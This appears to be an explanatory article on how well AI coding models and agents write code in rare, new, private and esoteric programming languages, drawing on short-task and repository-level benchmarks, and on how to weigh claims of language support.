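All twelve of those languages are popular. Giagnorio and colleagues also tested low-resource languages, which have little public code for a model to learn from, and no-resource languages, which are almost absent from the training data. Researchers draw these lines in different places, and Giagnorio and colleagues count R as low-resource even though it has nearly a million public projects.

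The models tested were GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, and the 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3. The 736 tasks consisted of 154 from HumanEval, 355 from MBPP and the 227 hard ones from McEval. Each model attempted each task ten times in each language, which produced about 265,000 programs. The table gives the average of the four models' pass@1 scores.

| Language | Public GitHub projects | HumanEval | MBPP | Hard tasks |
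|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 91.7% | 84.1% | 76.8% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 84.5% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| R | 981,000 | 62.6% | 64.1% | 55.8% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 80.6% | 68.9% | 62.8% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 61.9% | 61.5% | 49.1% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 74.2% | 75.4% | 54.7% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 67.4% | 60.4% | 36.4% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 0.5% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 9.6% | 16.9% | 0.9% |

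Across all tasks, the models averaged 79% in the two high-resource languages (Python and Java), 62% in the five low-resource ones, and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit.

Even 9% overstates what the models could do in the last two languages, because some of the tasks are trivial. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a cube. The prompt already contains the first line of the function in MoonBit:

```
fn volume_cube(l: Int) -> Int {
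```

The model only has to add `return l * l * l`, which it could have learned from Java or Rust. On the hard tasks, where knowledge of similar languages isn't enough, no model scored above 1.1% in either language.

Syntax errors made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. Java's share, about 30%, was unusually high for a better-known language, possibly because even a short Java program needs many declarations in the right places. But the models failed far fewer tasks in Java, so the number of syntax errors was much smaller.

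These models are old by late-2026 standards, which matters most for the newest languages. The training data of GPT-4o and o3-mini ended in October 2023. Gleam reached version 1.0 in March 2024, and before that month GitHub had only 560 public projects in Gleam and seven in MoonBit. The scores therefore show how a model performs when a language is newer than its training data. They are poor evidence of how well a 2026 model writes Gleam, because that model may have trained on two more years of Gleam code.

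### What examples, manuals and further training add

A company with its own language can't rely on the next model to learn it, because the code is private. Giagnorio and colleagues therefore tried several ways to teach existing models Gleam and MoonBit.

Adding code examples or documentation to the prompt helped with easy tasks. With the five most relevant examples of Gleam code for each task, GPT-4o's HumanEval score rose from 7.6% to 15.5%, but its score on the hard tasks only rose from 1.0% to 1.2%. Passages from the official documentation helped slightly less than examples in most comparisons. Examples also removed more syntax errors than documentation did, perhaps because a model learns grammar more easily from code than from explanations.

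Training worked better. The next table shows results for Qwen 2.5 Coder:

| Method | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hard | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 6.5% | 0.4% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| A short manual in the prompt | 15.6% | 1.8% | 32.5% | 6.6% |
| Training on functions paired with descriptions | 24.7% | 3.0% | 34.7% | 10.9% |
| Training the base model on all code and documentation | 33.0% | 12.5% | 41.6% | 25.9% |
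| The same, with instruction-following added back | 56.2% | 26.1% | 50.7% | 32.6% |

The manual's results are probably better than a company could expect, because the researchers wrote it to cover what the benchmark tasks needed.

The last two rows need some explanation. A base model is the version that exists before a developer trains it to follow instructions. Further training on raw code tends to damage a chat model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers trained the base model instead. They then restored the missing ability by arithmetic on the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

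new model = base model trained on Gleam + (chat model − base model)

The part in brackets is roughly what the original developer's instruction training changed. Adding it takes very little computation, but it requires a base model and a chat model with openly available weights.

The training data included only 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit, well below the average of roughly 160 million that Raihan and colleagues' taxonomy gives for languages in its bottom tier, although that average is probably too high. Even a little code can thus teach a model a good deal, at least when the model sees it five times at the end of training. The same files scattered through 6 trillion tokens of other material would probably teach it much less. A developer's count of files in a language therefore leaves out how the developer used them, which is important.

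### Cangjie, a language from 2024

A newer study, *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used larger models and a different young language, Cangjie. Cangjie is a general-purpose language for apps on HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, and became available in 2024. The researchers translated 248 Python tasks into Cangjie by hand. Of these, 164 are the HumanEval problems, and the other 84 require a class, a unit of code that groups data with several functions. Two more people with Cangjie experience reviewed every task.

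GPT-5's results depended mostly on what it received along with the task:

| What GPT-5 had | HumanEval tasks | Class tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 6.7% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| The task and a short syntax reference | 64.0% | 23.8% | 50.4% |
| Documentation and a compiler, used as an agent | 84.8% | 32.1% | 66.9% |

The syntax reference was only 2,146 tokens long and covered 20 topics, such as loops, strings and classes. All six models in the study gained at least 22 points from it. Without it, about 84% of the failures came from using other languages' syntax. For example, models would write `if x > 0:`, which is correct in Python, but Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition. With the reference, this share fell to 30%, and the most common error became calling library functions that don't exist or using real ones wrongly.

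GPT-5 evidently knew how to solve many of these problems but couldn't write the solutions in Cangjie. Its Cangjie scores of 4.8% and 50.4% are both accurate, so a report of either should include what was in the prompt.

It isn't clear why a short reference helped so much more with Cangjie than a manual did with Gleam. Model size is one likely reason. Cheng and colleagues left out models with fewer than 200 billion parameters because those scored close to zero in trial runs, whereas the model given the Gleam manual had 32 billion. Gleam may also be harder to learn from a summary, since it has no loops and no `return` statement.

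A model's general reputation was a poor guide to how well it wrote Cangjie. Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 15.3% without help, more than three times GPT-5's score. With the syntax reference, GPT-5 scored almost ten points higher than Kimi-K2.

### Languages designed to be difficult

Esoteric languages are an extreme case. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) set five models the same 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages. The esoteric languages include Brainfuck, whose programs are written with eight symbols for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any esoteric language, even with documentation in the prompt and several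 attempts at fixing errors. The esoteric-language problems that models did solve were all in the easiest of four groups.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop largely to the lack of training data, but also acknowledge that these languages are hard by design. The two causes are difficult to separate. People find Brainfuck difficult too, and a model might still perform poorly on it after training on many examples. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle an ordinary but rare language.

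A follow-up study by the same group changed the conditions by letting models run their programs, read the results and submit up to three answers per problem (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). GPT-5.4's score in Whitespace rose from 0% in the first study to 100%, and the model averaged 99.7% over four of the five languages.

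Part of this success came from avoiding the unfamiliar language. The two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code for them. When the researchers prohibited this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Generating the code with Python may not matter to a user who only needs a working program, but it matters more if someone has to read and maintain the result. One generated program was 24,500 bytes long, compared with 1,884 for the handwritten attempt it replaced.

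The other models in the study benefited much less. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%. Yet all six models had published scores between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the Python repair benchmark. Models with similar Python scores can differ greatly in how well they handle an unfamiliar language.

### Whether the amount of code predicts the score

Giagnorio and colleagues' results suggest that a reader can use the amount of public code to estimate how well a model writes an untested language only when that amount is very large or very small. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders. The rank correlation between the number of GitHub projects and the average HumanEval score is 0.8 for all nine languages, but Python and Java at the top and Gleam and MoonBit at the bottom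 account for nearly all of this. For the five languages in between, the correlation is −0.1 on HumanEval, 0.3 on MBPP and 0.8 on the hard tasks. These values are very uncertain with only five languages, but the number of projects is clearly a poor guide to a HumanEval score in this range.

Models don't always do better in the language with more projects, and Lua and R are the clearest example. R has almost twice as many projects as Lua, but the models did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was o3-mini, which scored 80.1% in R and 69.1% in Lua on the hard tasks. The models also did better in MoonBit than in Gleam in 10 of 12 comparisons, although MoonBit has about a seventh as many projects.

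The esoteric languages are also exceptions to the pattern. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 GitHub projects labelled "Brainfuck" and 125 labelled "Whitespace". All six models did better in Whitespace than in Brainfuck when they could run their code. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, solved 81.3% of the problems in Whitespace and 5.0% in Brainfuck.

Project counts are also a crude measure because they don't show how long the projects are, how good the code is or whether it resembles the test tasks. Much public R code analyses data, for instance, and may do little to help a model solve the short puzzles that make up HumanEval.

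### Whether resemblance to a known language helps

Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that the models did well in Lua because Lua resembles Python more than R does. Such transfer from a similar language could also explain MoonBit's lead over Gleam, since MoonBit's function signatures look much like Rust's.

A theory of this kind needs a measure of resemblance, or it can explain any result after the fact. Yun, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Language Boundaries*, propose one for 19 languages:

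1. They chose 21 features that most languages share in some form, such as loops, function returns and error handling.
2. GPT-4o wrote 100 short pieces of code for each feature in each language, with matching content across languages.
3. A code model turned each piece into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar pieces close together.
4. The researchers compared the languages' vectors and grouped the closest ones into families.

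C, C++, Java and Swift ended up in one family, and Go was the language most similar to all the others. To test whether the families were useful, the researchers gave a model extra training on Java, which improved its score at summarising Swift code in English by 19.83%. The score measured how closely the summary's wording matched a reference. This is some evidence for transfer within a family, but it doesn't show that a model trained on Java writes better Swift.

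The scores in *Multi-LCB* allow a more direct check. If TypeScript had been untested, a guess based on each model's JavaScript score would have been off by a median of about two points across the 24 sets of results, and a guess based on its Python score by about eight. So for two languages this close, the better-known one is a good guide, although the guess from JavaScript would have missed by more than 22 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B because of that model's odd JavaScript score.

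The advantage is smaller for more distantly related languages. Kotlin runs on the same platform as Java and can use Java's libraries, but guessing the Kotlin score from Java would have missed by a median of five points, compared with between three and four when guessing from Python. The largest error was smaller with Java, however, at 24 points compared with 47 with Python.

Similarity to a more familiar language can also cause errors. Most of the models' errors in Cangjie came from using the syntax of more familiar languages. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 a correct Python solution along with the syntax reference and asked for the same program in Cangjie. Its score on the HumanEval tasks fell from 64.0% to 44.5%, and the share of programs that compiled fell by a similar amount. The Python code apparently led the model to fall back on Python's syntax. A language that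 differs in small ways from a familiar one may therefore be harder for a model than the similarity suggests.

### Estimating a score for an untested language

The results support rough expectations for four kinds of language. These expectations apply to short tasks where the model has no documentation and can't run its code.

| Kind of untested language | What to expect | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
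| Almost identical to a tested language | Usually within a few points of that language | TypeScript and JavaScript |
| Established, with tens of thousands of public projects or more | 5 to 45 points below Python | R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket |
| Newer than the model's training data, or private | At most about 20%, and close to zero on hard tasks | Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie |
| Unusual in its basic design | Close to zero | Brainfuck, Whitespace and Unlambda |

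The range in the second row covers all 60 comparisons possible from Giagnorio and colleagues' results, across five languages, four models and three benchmarks. Every score was lower than the same model's Python score on the same tasks, by an average of 22 points.

Suppose a model of that generation scores 90% on HumanEval in Python, and a user wants to know how well it writes OCaml. If OCaml behaves like the other five languages, the best guess is about 68%, and anything from 48% to 82% would be unsurprising. The model can therefore probably write some working OCaml, but the range is too wide to tell whether it is reliable, because a tool that fails one time in five needs much less checking than one that fails half the time.

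The range would be narrower if it covered only one model. On the hard Haskell tasks, o3-mini scored 84.0% and Qwen 3 scored 27.0%, although they were only 19 points apart in Python. A model's own scores in a few low-resource languages are therefore a better guide to its performance in an untested language than the general range is. An average that includes Python and Java would be much less useful.

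For the best current models, the gap between Python and other established languages has probably narrowed. GPT-6 Astra averaged 87.4% on database engines in 20 languages, which would be hard to do if it scored very low in many of them. A language like Gleam may also move from the third row to the second as people publish more code in it and developers train new models on that code. A company's private language stays in the third row even with newer models, unless the company trains its own model or includes the missing information in the prompt.

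Whether a model's developer lists a language as supported hardly changes these estimates. Qwen's list of 358 languages omits Gleam and MoonBit, which fits the Qwen models' low scores in them. But it includes MiniD, which has so little public code that it probably belongs in the third row too.

The estimates are also likely too high for many of the languages on a long list. Researchers chose R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket partly because test tasks for them already existed, and Gleam and MoonBit partly because they had good documentation and people who could answer questions. Many untested languages have none of these advantages.

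## Whole projects and coding agents

The estimates above are for short tasks, but most professional programming means changing existing projects. A model that writes good Haskell functions can still fail at this, often for reasons that have little to do with Haskell's grammar.

### What a project adds

A project first has to build, which means a build tool downloads its libraries and compiles everything in the right order. Most languages have their own build tools and configuration files. The project also fixes the version of each library, so a function call from an old tutorial may not work. The newest versions may be missing from a model's training data. The main training data described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, for example, stops at September 30, 2025.

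Projects also have conventions for names, error handling and tests that no compiler enforces, and maintainers may reject working code that ignores them. Changes to a project are much larger than a HumanEval answer. *Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) collected real changes to projects in 13 less common languages. On average, these changes added 415 lines and touched 13 files.

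One of their Haskell tasks shows how a model can write correct code but miss some of the places that need changing. The project, cardano-ledger, implements the accounting rules of the Cardano blockchain. The task was to remove one kind of declaration, called a `NoThunks` instance, from certain groups of error types throughout the code. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 removed many of these declarations but left five in the code for a protocol called TPraos. The program still compiled and passed the original tests, which checked only a few error types elsewhere. When the researchers extended the tests to the rest of the project, exactly those five cases failed. A short task can't reveal this kind of mistake because it has no other files for the model to overlook.

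### From a bug report to a test

Repository-level benchmarks take their tasks from a project's own history. Kabir Khandpur built SWE-bench Multilingual with the SWE-bench team in 2025, as follows:

1. He chose nine popular languages and looked for well-known projects with many reported issues. He discarded about 30% of the projects because they wouldn't build on his machine, or because building or testing them took too long.
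2. He collected issues that a pull request had resolved, provided the pull request included tests. He rejected vague issues and tests that would fail valid solutions, for example by checking for one exact error message.
3. For each issue, he restored the project to its state before the fix and installed what it needed in a container, a sealed environment with its own software.
4. He ran the new tests and discarded the task if they already passed. He then applied the original fix and confirmed that they passed with it.

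The agent receives the issue and the old code. It solves the task if its changes make the new tests pass without breaking tests that passed before. Requiring clear issues and fair tests favours tasks with small fixes, and the median fix in SWE-bench Multilingual changes ten lines.

The table compares this benchmark with three others that developers often cite. Aider Polyglot consists of practice exercises from the teaching website Exercism, so it isn't a repository-level benchmark. The model gets a second try after seeing which tests failed.

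| Benchmark | Languages | Tasks | High score | Worn out for the best models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby, Rust | 300 | 96.6% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | Yes |
| Multi-SWE-bench | C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, Rust | 1,632 | 52.7% (MiniMax M2.7, by May 2026) | No, but it has few recent results |
| SWE-PolyBench | Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, Python | 2,110 | – | Unclear |
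| Aider Polyglot | C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python, Rust | 225 | 88% (GPT-5, August 2025) | Nearly |

SWE-bench Multilingual quickly became too easy for the strongest models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of it in 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 reports 89.1%, and LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a leaderboard page, lists Fable 5.2 at 96.6%. The benchmark can still separate weaker models, since the same page shows two IBM models at 30.8% and 41.9%.

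Fable 5.2's score is an average over nine languages, but it is high enough to limit how poorly the model could have done in the languages with the most tasks. The model failed about ten of the 300 tasks. Even if all ten failures were in Go, which has 42 tasks, it would have solved about three quarters of the Go tasks. C++ has only 12 tasks, so the model's score there could be as low as around 15%.

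*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, is larger, with 1,632 tasks that 68 annotators selected from 2,456 candidates. The conference version, *Multi-SWE-Bench*, adds Python and has 2,132 tasks. The extra 500 probably come from SWE-bench Verified, which is the same size. LLM Stats' *Multi-SWE-Bench* leaderboard lists only six models, and the top three are all from MiniMax, so the 52.7% is probably well below what the best current models could do. Anthropic's summary of results for Fable 5.1 includes SWE-bench Multilingual but none of the other three benchmarks.

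### Thirteen less common languages

None of those four benchmarks would help someone who works in Elixir or OCaml. Dobrovolskii and his colleagues at Nebius, a cloud computing company, published Longtail-SWE in November 2026. It has 202 tasks from 129 projects in Clojure, Dart, Elixir, Erlang, F#, Haskell, Julia, Kotlin, Lua, OCaml, R, Scala and Swift.

Less common languages have fewer suitable issues, so a benchmark builder who discards every flawed task may have almost none left. The Nebius team repaired flawed tasks instead. They began with 3,261 candidates, and Moonshot's model Kimi K3 removed those whose descriptions looked beyond repair, which left 2,640. An agent then tried to set up each project and run its tests before and after the original fix, and it succeeded for 1,247 tasks.

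Next, a model attempted each task, and a second model read the attempt and judged whether any failure came from the first model or from a flaw in the task. If the task was flawed, a repair agent revised the tests or clarified the description, and the cycle began again. Three different judge models had to approve each task, and they approved 533. The team then dropped most of the tasks that a fairly small model, Qwen 3.8 27B, solved in all three attempts. After a final audit by people and models, 202 tasks remained.

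In one Erlang task, the task was to make a program accept a description in a second text format. Opus 5.5 did this correctly in all three attempts, but each failed the original tests because they also required the program to convert descriptions in the old format, which nobody had asked for. All three solutions pass the repaired tests. For 63 tasks, the repairs left the task description unchanged, so the team could run the same Opus 5.5 solutions against both sets of tests. The success rate was 29.1% with the old tests and 67.2% with the repaired ones.

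So more than half of the apparent failures on those tasks came from the tests rather than the model. The team had kept and repaired these tasks, so the share could differ in another benchmark. Still, a low project score in a rare language may be due more to faults in the benchmark than to the model.

The judges were good at finding faults but too strict. Two engineers independently reviewed 65 tasks from different stages of the process and at first agreed only slightly more often than chance. After discussion, they agreed that 51 were faulty. The judges caught 49 of these but also rejected 7 of the 14 sound tasks. This check doesn't give an error rate for the final 202 tasks, because nobody outside the project has audited them.

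The team tested nine model configurations in the same kind of agent program, giving each three attempts per task. The table shows five of them. Each score is the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Language | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | Qwen 3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clojure | 13 | 82.1% | 74.4% | 51.3% | 64.1% | 38.5% |
| Dart | 14 | 71.4% | 61.9% | 81.0% | 66.7% | 38.1% |
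| Elixir | 23 | 75.4% | 81.2% | 72.5% | 53.6% | 30.4% |
| Erlang | 12 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 86.1% | 83.3% | 58.3% |
| F# | 16 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 81.3% | 47.9% | 29.2% |
| Haskell | 14 | 92.9% | 95.2% | 83.3% | 76.2% | 52.4% |
| Julia | 27 | 86.4% | 93.8% | 85.2% | 76.5% | 38.3% |
| Kotlin | 12 | 77.8% | 63.9% | 72.2% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Lua | 13 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 66.7% | 51.3% |
| OCaml | 13 | 84.6% | 76.9% | 64.1% | 56.4% | 28.2% |
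| R | 14 | 78.6% | 78.6% | 76.2% | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Scala | 18 | 87.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 53.7% | 44.4% |
| Swift | 13 | 69.2% | 64.1% | 69.2% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| All | 202 | 81.5% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 63.7% | 42.7% |

The other four were GPT-5.6 Luna (71.5%), DeepSeek V4 Flash (56.1%), GLM-5.3-Flash (48.2%) and Qwen 3.6 27B (16.7%).

Opus 5.5 succeeded in at least two thirds of its attempts in every language, on tasks the team chose partly for their difficulty. This gives OCaml and Elixir programmers direct evidence that the strongest models can do real work in those languages, which no list of supported languages provides.

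The scores for single languages are rough, though. With 13 tasks and a score near 80%, random variation in which tasks were selected could alone move the result by about 20 points either way. GPT-6.1 Sol beats its predecessor overall but trails it by 19 points in F#, a gap of three tasks out of 16. That is too little evidence to justify going back to the older model for F#, but a user might reasonably try both.

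Comparing languages is even riskier. The team wanted at least 15 tasks per language before the final audit, so in languages with few hard tasks, they kept some that Qwen 3.8 had solved every time. This may explain the odd results in R, where Qwen 3.8 scored 69.0%, compared with 42.7% overall. As with AutoCodeBench, a language can look easy because the difficulty filter removed fewer of its easy tasks.

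A model's reliability matters as well as its average score. Opus 5.5 solved 89.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 73.8% all three times. Qwen 3.8 solved 62.4% at least once and 20.8% all three times. For a programmer who can't judge the result, the share solved all three times matters more than the share solved at least once.

### Whether short tasks and projects rank languages alike

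The evidence suggests that a model's best languages on short tasks are not reliably its best on projects, so the many short benchmarks can't substitute for the few large ones.

Four of the languages that Giagnorio and colleagues tested are also in Longtail-SWE, but their order there is almost reversed. On HumanEval the order, from best to worst, was Lua, Julia, R and Haskell. On Longtail-SWE, Haskell has the highest average over all nine configurations (72.8%), followed by R (69.0%), Lua (67.2%) and Julia (65.7%). The two studies have no model in common, so the reason may just be that newer models have improved more in Haskell.

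A closer match comes from *Multi-LCB* and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which tested DeepSeek models a generation apart on short tasks and on projects respectively.

| Language | DeepSeek-R1, short tasks | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, projects |
|---|---|---|
| C++ (with C on projects) | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| Java | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Python | 66.3% | 68.0% |
| Rust | 63.1% | 79.1% |
| Ruby | 62.4% | 72.7% |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 61.8% | 74.4% |
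| PHP | 61.6% | 76.7% |
| Go | 55.0% | 50.0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.3, but it is close to zero without Go, which is last in both. Python is third on short tasks and second to last on projects.

Sharma and colleagues compare the same models on contest problems from LiveCodeBench, the source of Multi-LCB's problems, and on repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, though only in Python. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2% on the contest problems and GPT-5.4 mini scored 81.5%, but their scores on the repair tasks were nearly equal, at 73.3% and 73.0%. For these two models, the contest scores were therefore a poor guide to which was better at fixing bugs.

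Go shows how a few projects can determine a language's rank. All 11 models in Claw-SWE-Bench did worst in Go. *SWE-Trail* (2026) also found Go lowest on SWE-bench Multilingual, with 34% to 37% of tasks solved in three set-ups, while every other language was above 55%. Both results probably rest on the same Go tasks, because Claw-SWE-Bench's percentages fit SWE-bench Multilingual's task counts exactly (GPT-5.5's 61.9% in Go is 26 of 42). A third of these tasks come from one project, the web server Caddy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved two of the 14 Caddy tasks (14%) but 39% of the other Go tasks. Caddy may therefore account for much of Go's low rank.

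The ranking of languages differs between benchmarks. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), which covers six languages, the average share of tasks solved was highest in Java, at 37.1%, and lowest in JavaScript, at 12.7%. In *LoLBench* (2026), where tasks require much larger changes, Java came last of six language groups. Agents passed an average of 6.0% of the new tests in Java, compared with 48.5% in C and C++. Saying that a model is "better at Java than at Go" therefore means little without naming the benchmark. It is safer to compare models within one language, on the same tasks.

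### The argument that lists no longer matter

A list of a model's training languages shows what it may have learned beforehand, but a coding agent can also learn during a task. Like a programmer who joins a Kotlin team without knowing Kotlin, it can read the manual, try things, and fix what the compiler rejects, but much faster. If it can learn what it needs this way, its training data matters less, and the list is less useful for judging language support.

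The argument holds only if the agent can access the documentation, the language's tools run and report errors usefully, the model can use those reports to improve its code, and there is a way to tell when the work is finished.

Where all four hold, the 2026 results support it strongly. The best evidence is that GPT-5 improved in Cangjie when it had documentation and a compiler, and GPT-5.4 improved in Whitespace when it could run its programs. In both cases the model stayed the same while its tools changed. Longtail-SWE is weaker evidence because every model had tools and the languages are established, with public code to train on.

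The third condition often fails for weaker models. Sharma and colleagues limited how many times an agent could run code on each problem. Raising the limit helped Claude Opus 4.6 in both languages they tried, Brainfuck and Befunge-98. It helped Sonnet 4.6 only in Befunge-98, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom in both, even with no limit.

Advice alone didn't help much either. The strongest agents had succeeded by using Python to generate Brainfuck programs. The researchers gave the other agents a written description of this strategy, but Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 problems. When they also gave it ready-made helper code, it solved 64. Haiku 4.5 solved only seven with the same code. A company that wants an agent to use its private language may therefore get more from a small library of working tools than from written instructions, provided the model is good enough to use the tools.

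Longtail-SWE shows a similar divide, with scores ranging from 16.7% to 81.5% across nine configurations that all ran in the same kind of agent program. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 314 steps per attempt and Opus 5.5 averaged 53, but the extra steps did not make up for GLM-5.3-Flash being the weaker model, and it solved 48.2% of the tasks.

Tools often aren't enough for very large changes, even in popular languages. *LoLBench* tested 28 combinations of model and agent program, and the median combination solved no tasks in six of seven language groups. All seven groups consist of widely used languages, so better coverage of rare languages would do little to improve these results.

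So the argument holds for the strongest agents doing ordinary work in a language with free, working tools. In that case, knowing that the language was in the training data adds little to a project score. The argument fails for small models, which are often the ones companies run on their own machines.

### Support belongs to the model and its tools

If tools can supply what a model's training did not, a claim of language support that covers only the model is incomplete. The agent program in which a model performs best can vary by language. In *LoLBench*, Claude Opus 5 did better on C and C++ tasks in the agent program OpenCode and better on Python tasks in Claude Code. In *SWE-Nexus*, Claude Code had the best average in four of the six languages, but OpenCode led in Java and a third program, Cline, solved the most tasks in Kotlin.

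*Zero2Repo* (2026), in which agents build a project from an empty folder, found that changing the agent program changed a model's result by up to three tasks out of 17. Each combination of model and agent program had only one run per task, so part of that difference could be luck.

Some of the difference comes from tools made for one language. Khandpur notes that many open-source agent frameworks depend on Python-specific tools, such as bug-locating software that can only parse Python. A model in such a framework can't work properly on a Rust project, even if it has learned Rust well. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes an agent that uses a debugger to watch a program as it runs. To move the agent from Python to Go, its developers replaced the Python debugger with one for Go and kept the rest of the design. The agent then solved 36.0% of a set of Go issues, compared with 32.0% and 30.0% for two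 other agents using the same model. This modest gain required a good Go debugger, and many rarer languages don't have an equivalent.

Training can also make a model depend on a particular agent program. The Qwen team trained versions of its model on records of different programs at work and found that skill gained with one carried over poorly to others. Training on records from OpenHands, a program specialised for software repairs, helped little in SWE-agent, although training on SWE-agent records worked moderately well in OpenHands.

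A claim about support should name the model version, its effort setting, the agent program and the language tools available to it, so that another person can check it. Instead of "supports Haskell", a good claim would be that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 42 attempts at 14 Haskell tasks, at high effort, in a program similar to SWE-agent and with each project's libraries already installed.

### Where the tools are missing

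Benchmarks leave out the projects in which an agent would have the most trouble. Khandpur dropped projects that wouldn't build or took too long. Longtail-SWE lost more than half of its screened candidates when they were run, and it prepared the environment in advance for the rest. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can get a neglected project to build.

Running tasks in containers may also exclude part of a language's normal use. Longtail-SWE runs its Swift tasks in Docker containers, which normally use Linux, but building an iPhone app requires Apple's software on a Mac. A Swift score from such a benchmark is probably better evidence about libraries and server programs than about iPhone apps.

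A company's private language can be harder still. Its compiler may need a licence or special hardware that the agent doesn't have, and its manual may be out of date. Even complete documentation isn't always enough, since it brought only small gains on hard tasks in Gleam and MoonBit. A compiler also helps less in languages such as R and Lua, which leave most checks until the program runs. The agent then learns about a mistake only if it runs the part of the program that contains it.

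An agent can check its own repair only if it has tests or can write them. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) measures how well agents write tests that reproduce reported bugs in eight languages. Python was the only language with an above-average success rate in every configuration. The best configuration, Claude Code with Opus 5, succeeded on only 52.5% of the C++ bugs, although the C++ cases may have been unusually difficult. In a C++ project without tests, an agent would therefore often lack a reliable way to check its repair.

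The Haskell failure in cardano-ledger happened in much better conditions, with a working compiler and a test suite, but neither caught it. A Haskell programmer who knew the project might have searched for leftover declarations. Someone who had relied on the agent because they didn't know Haskell would probably have accepted the change.

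## How to check a claim about one language

Someone who wants a model for Fortran or Elixir can usually find the existing evidence in a few hours, and can produce much of what is missing in a few days. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so a reader can stop searching once the evidence is good enough for the work and skip to the last step.

1. Find the developer's exact words and the full list. Note the model version, the date and the verb, because "trained on" promises less than "proficient in". Search for old names too, since Qwen's list has Nim only as "Nimrod".
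2. Decide what the work requires, such as code that parses, short functions that pass tests, or changes that hold up in a real project.
3. Look for a per-language score from the developer. Technical reports are more likely to have one than download pages, sometimes in an appendix.
4. Look for scores from other testers. Start with benchmarks that include the language, then try the forums where its programmers meet.
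5. Check that each score belongs to the same model version and that the tasks resemble the work. Look for signs of a faulty harness, such as a score near zero in a popular language.
6. If nothing suitable turns up, run a small test.
7. Write down the conclusion with the model version, the date and a grade for the evidence.

### Five grades of evidence

| Grade | Evidence about this model in this language |
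|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's list names the language, and there is nothing else |
| 2 | Indirect evidence: a score for a related model or another version, an average that includes the language, or users' accounts |
| 3 | A score on short tasks from one tester |
| 4 | Scores on short tasks from two or more independent testers, or a result on real projects from one |
| 5 | Results on real projects from two or more independent testers who used different projects |

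The grade describes the amount of evidence, not how good the model is. The evidence on GPT-4o in Gleam is grade 3, and it shows that GPT-4o writes Gleam badly. The evidence on Claude Opus 5.5 in Haskell is grade 4 because one team tested it on real Haskell projects.

Testers count as independent only if each ran the model. The two papers that repeat Mistral's C# score for Codestral, for example, add no independent evidence for it. When a developer releases a new version of a model, the evidence for that version starts again at grade 1 or 2.

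### How far off a score can be

If a model passes 30 of 50 tasks, its score is 60%, but another 50 tasks of the same kind might have given 52% or 68%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the model's true pass rate 95% of the time.

The usual formula for the margin on either side of the score is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

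where p is the score and n the number of tasks. For 30 out of 50 it gives 13.6 percentage points. The formula breaks down at the extremes, because a model that fails every task gets a margin of zero, as if its true rate were certain to be 0%.

It is also unreliable for small benchmarks in general, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Position* (2025). They simulated thousands of benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the usual "95%" interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

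(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

SciPy, a free Python library, calculates it in one line:

```
binomtest(30, 50).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
```

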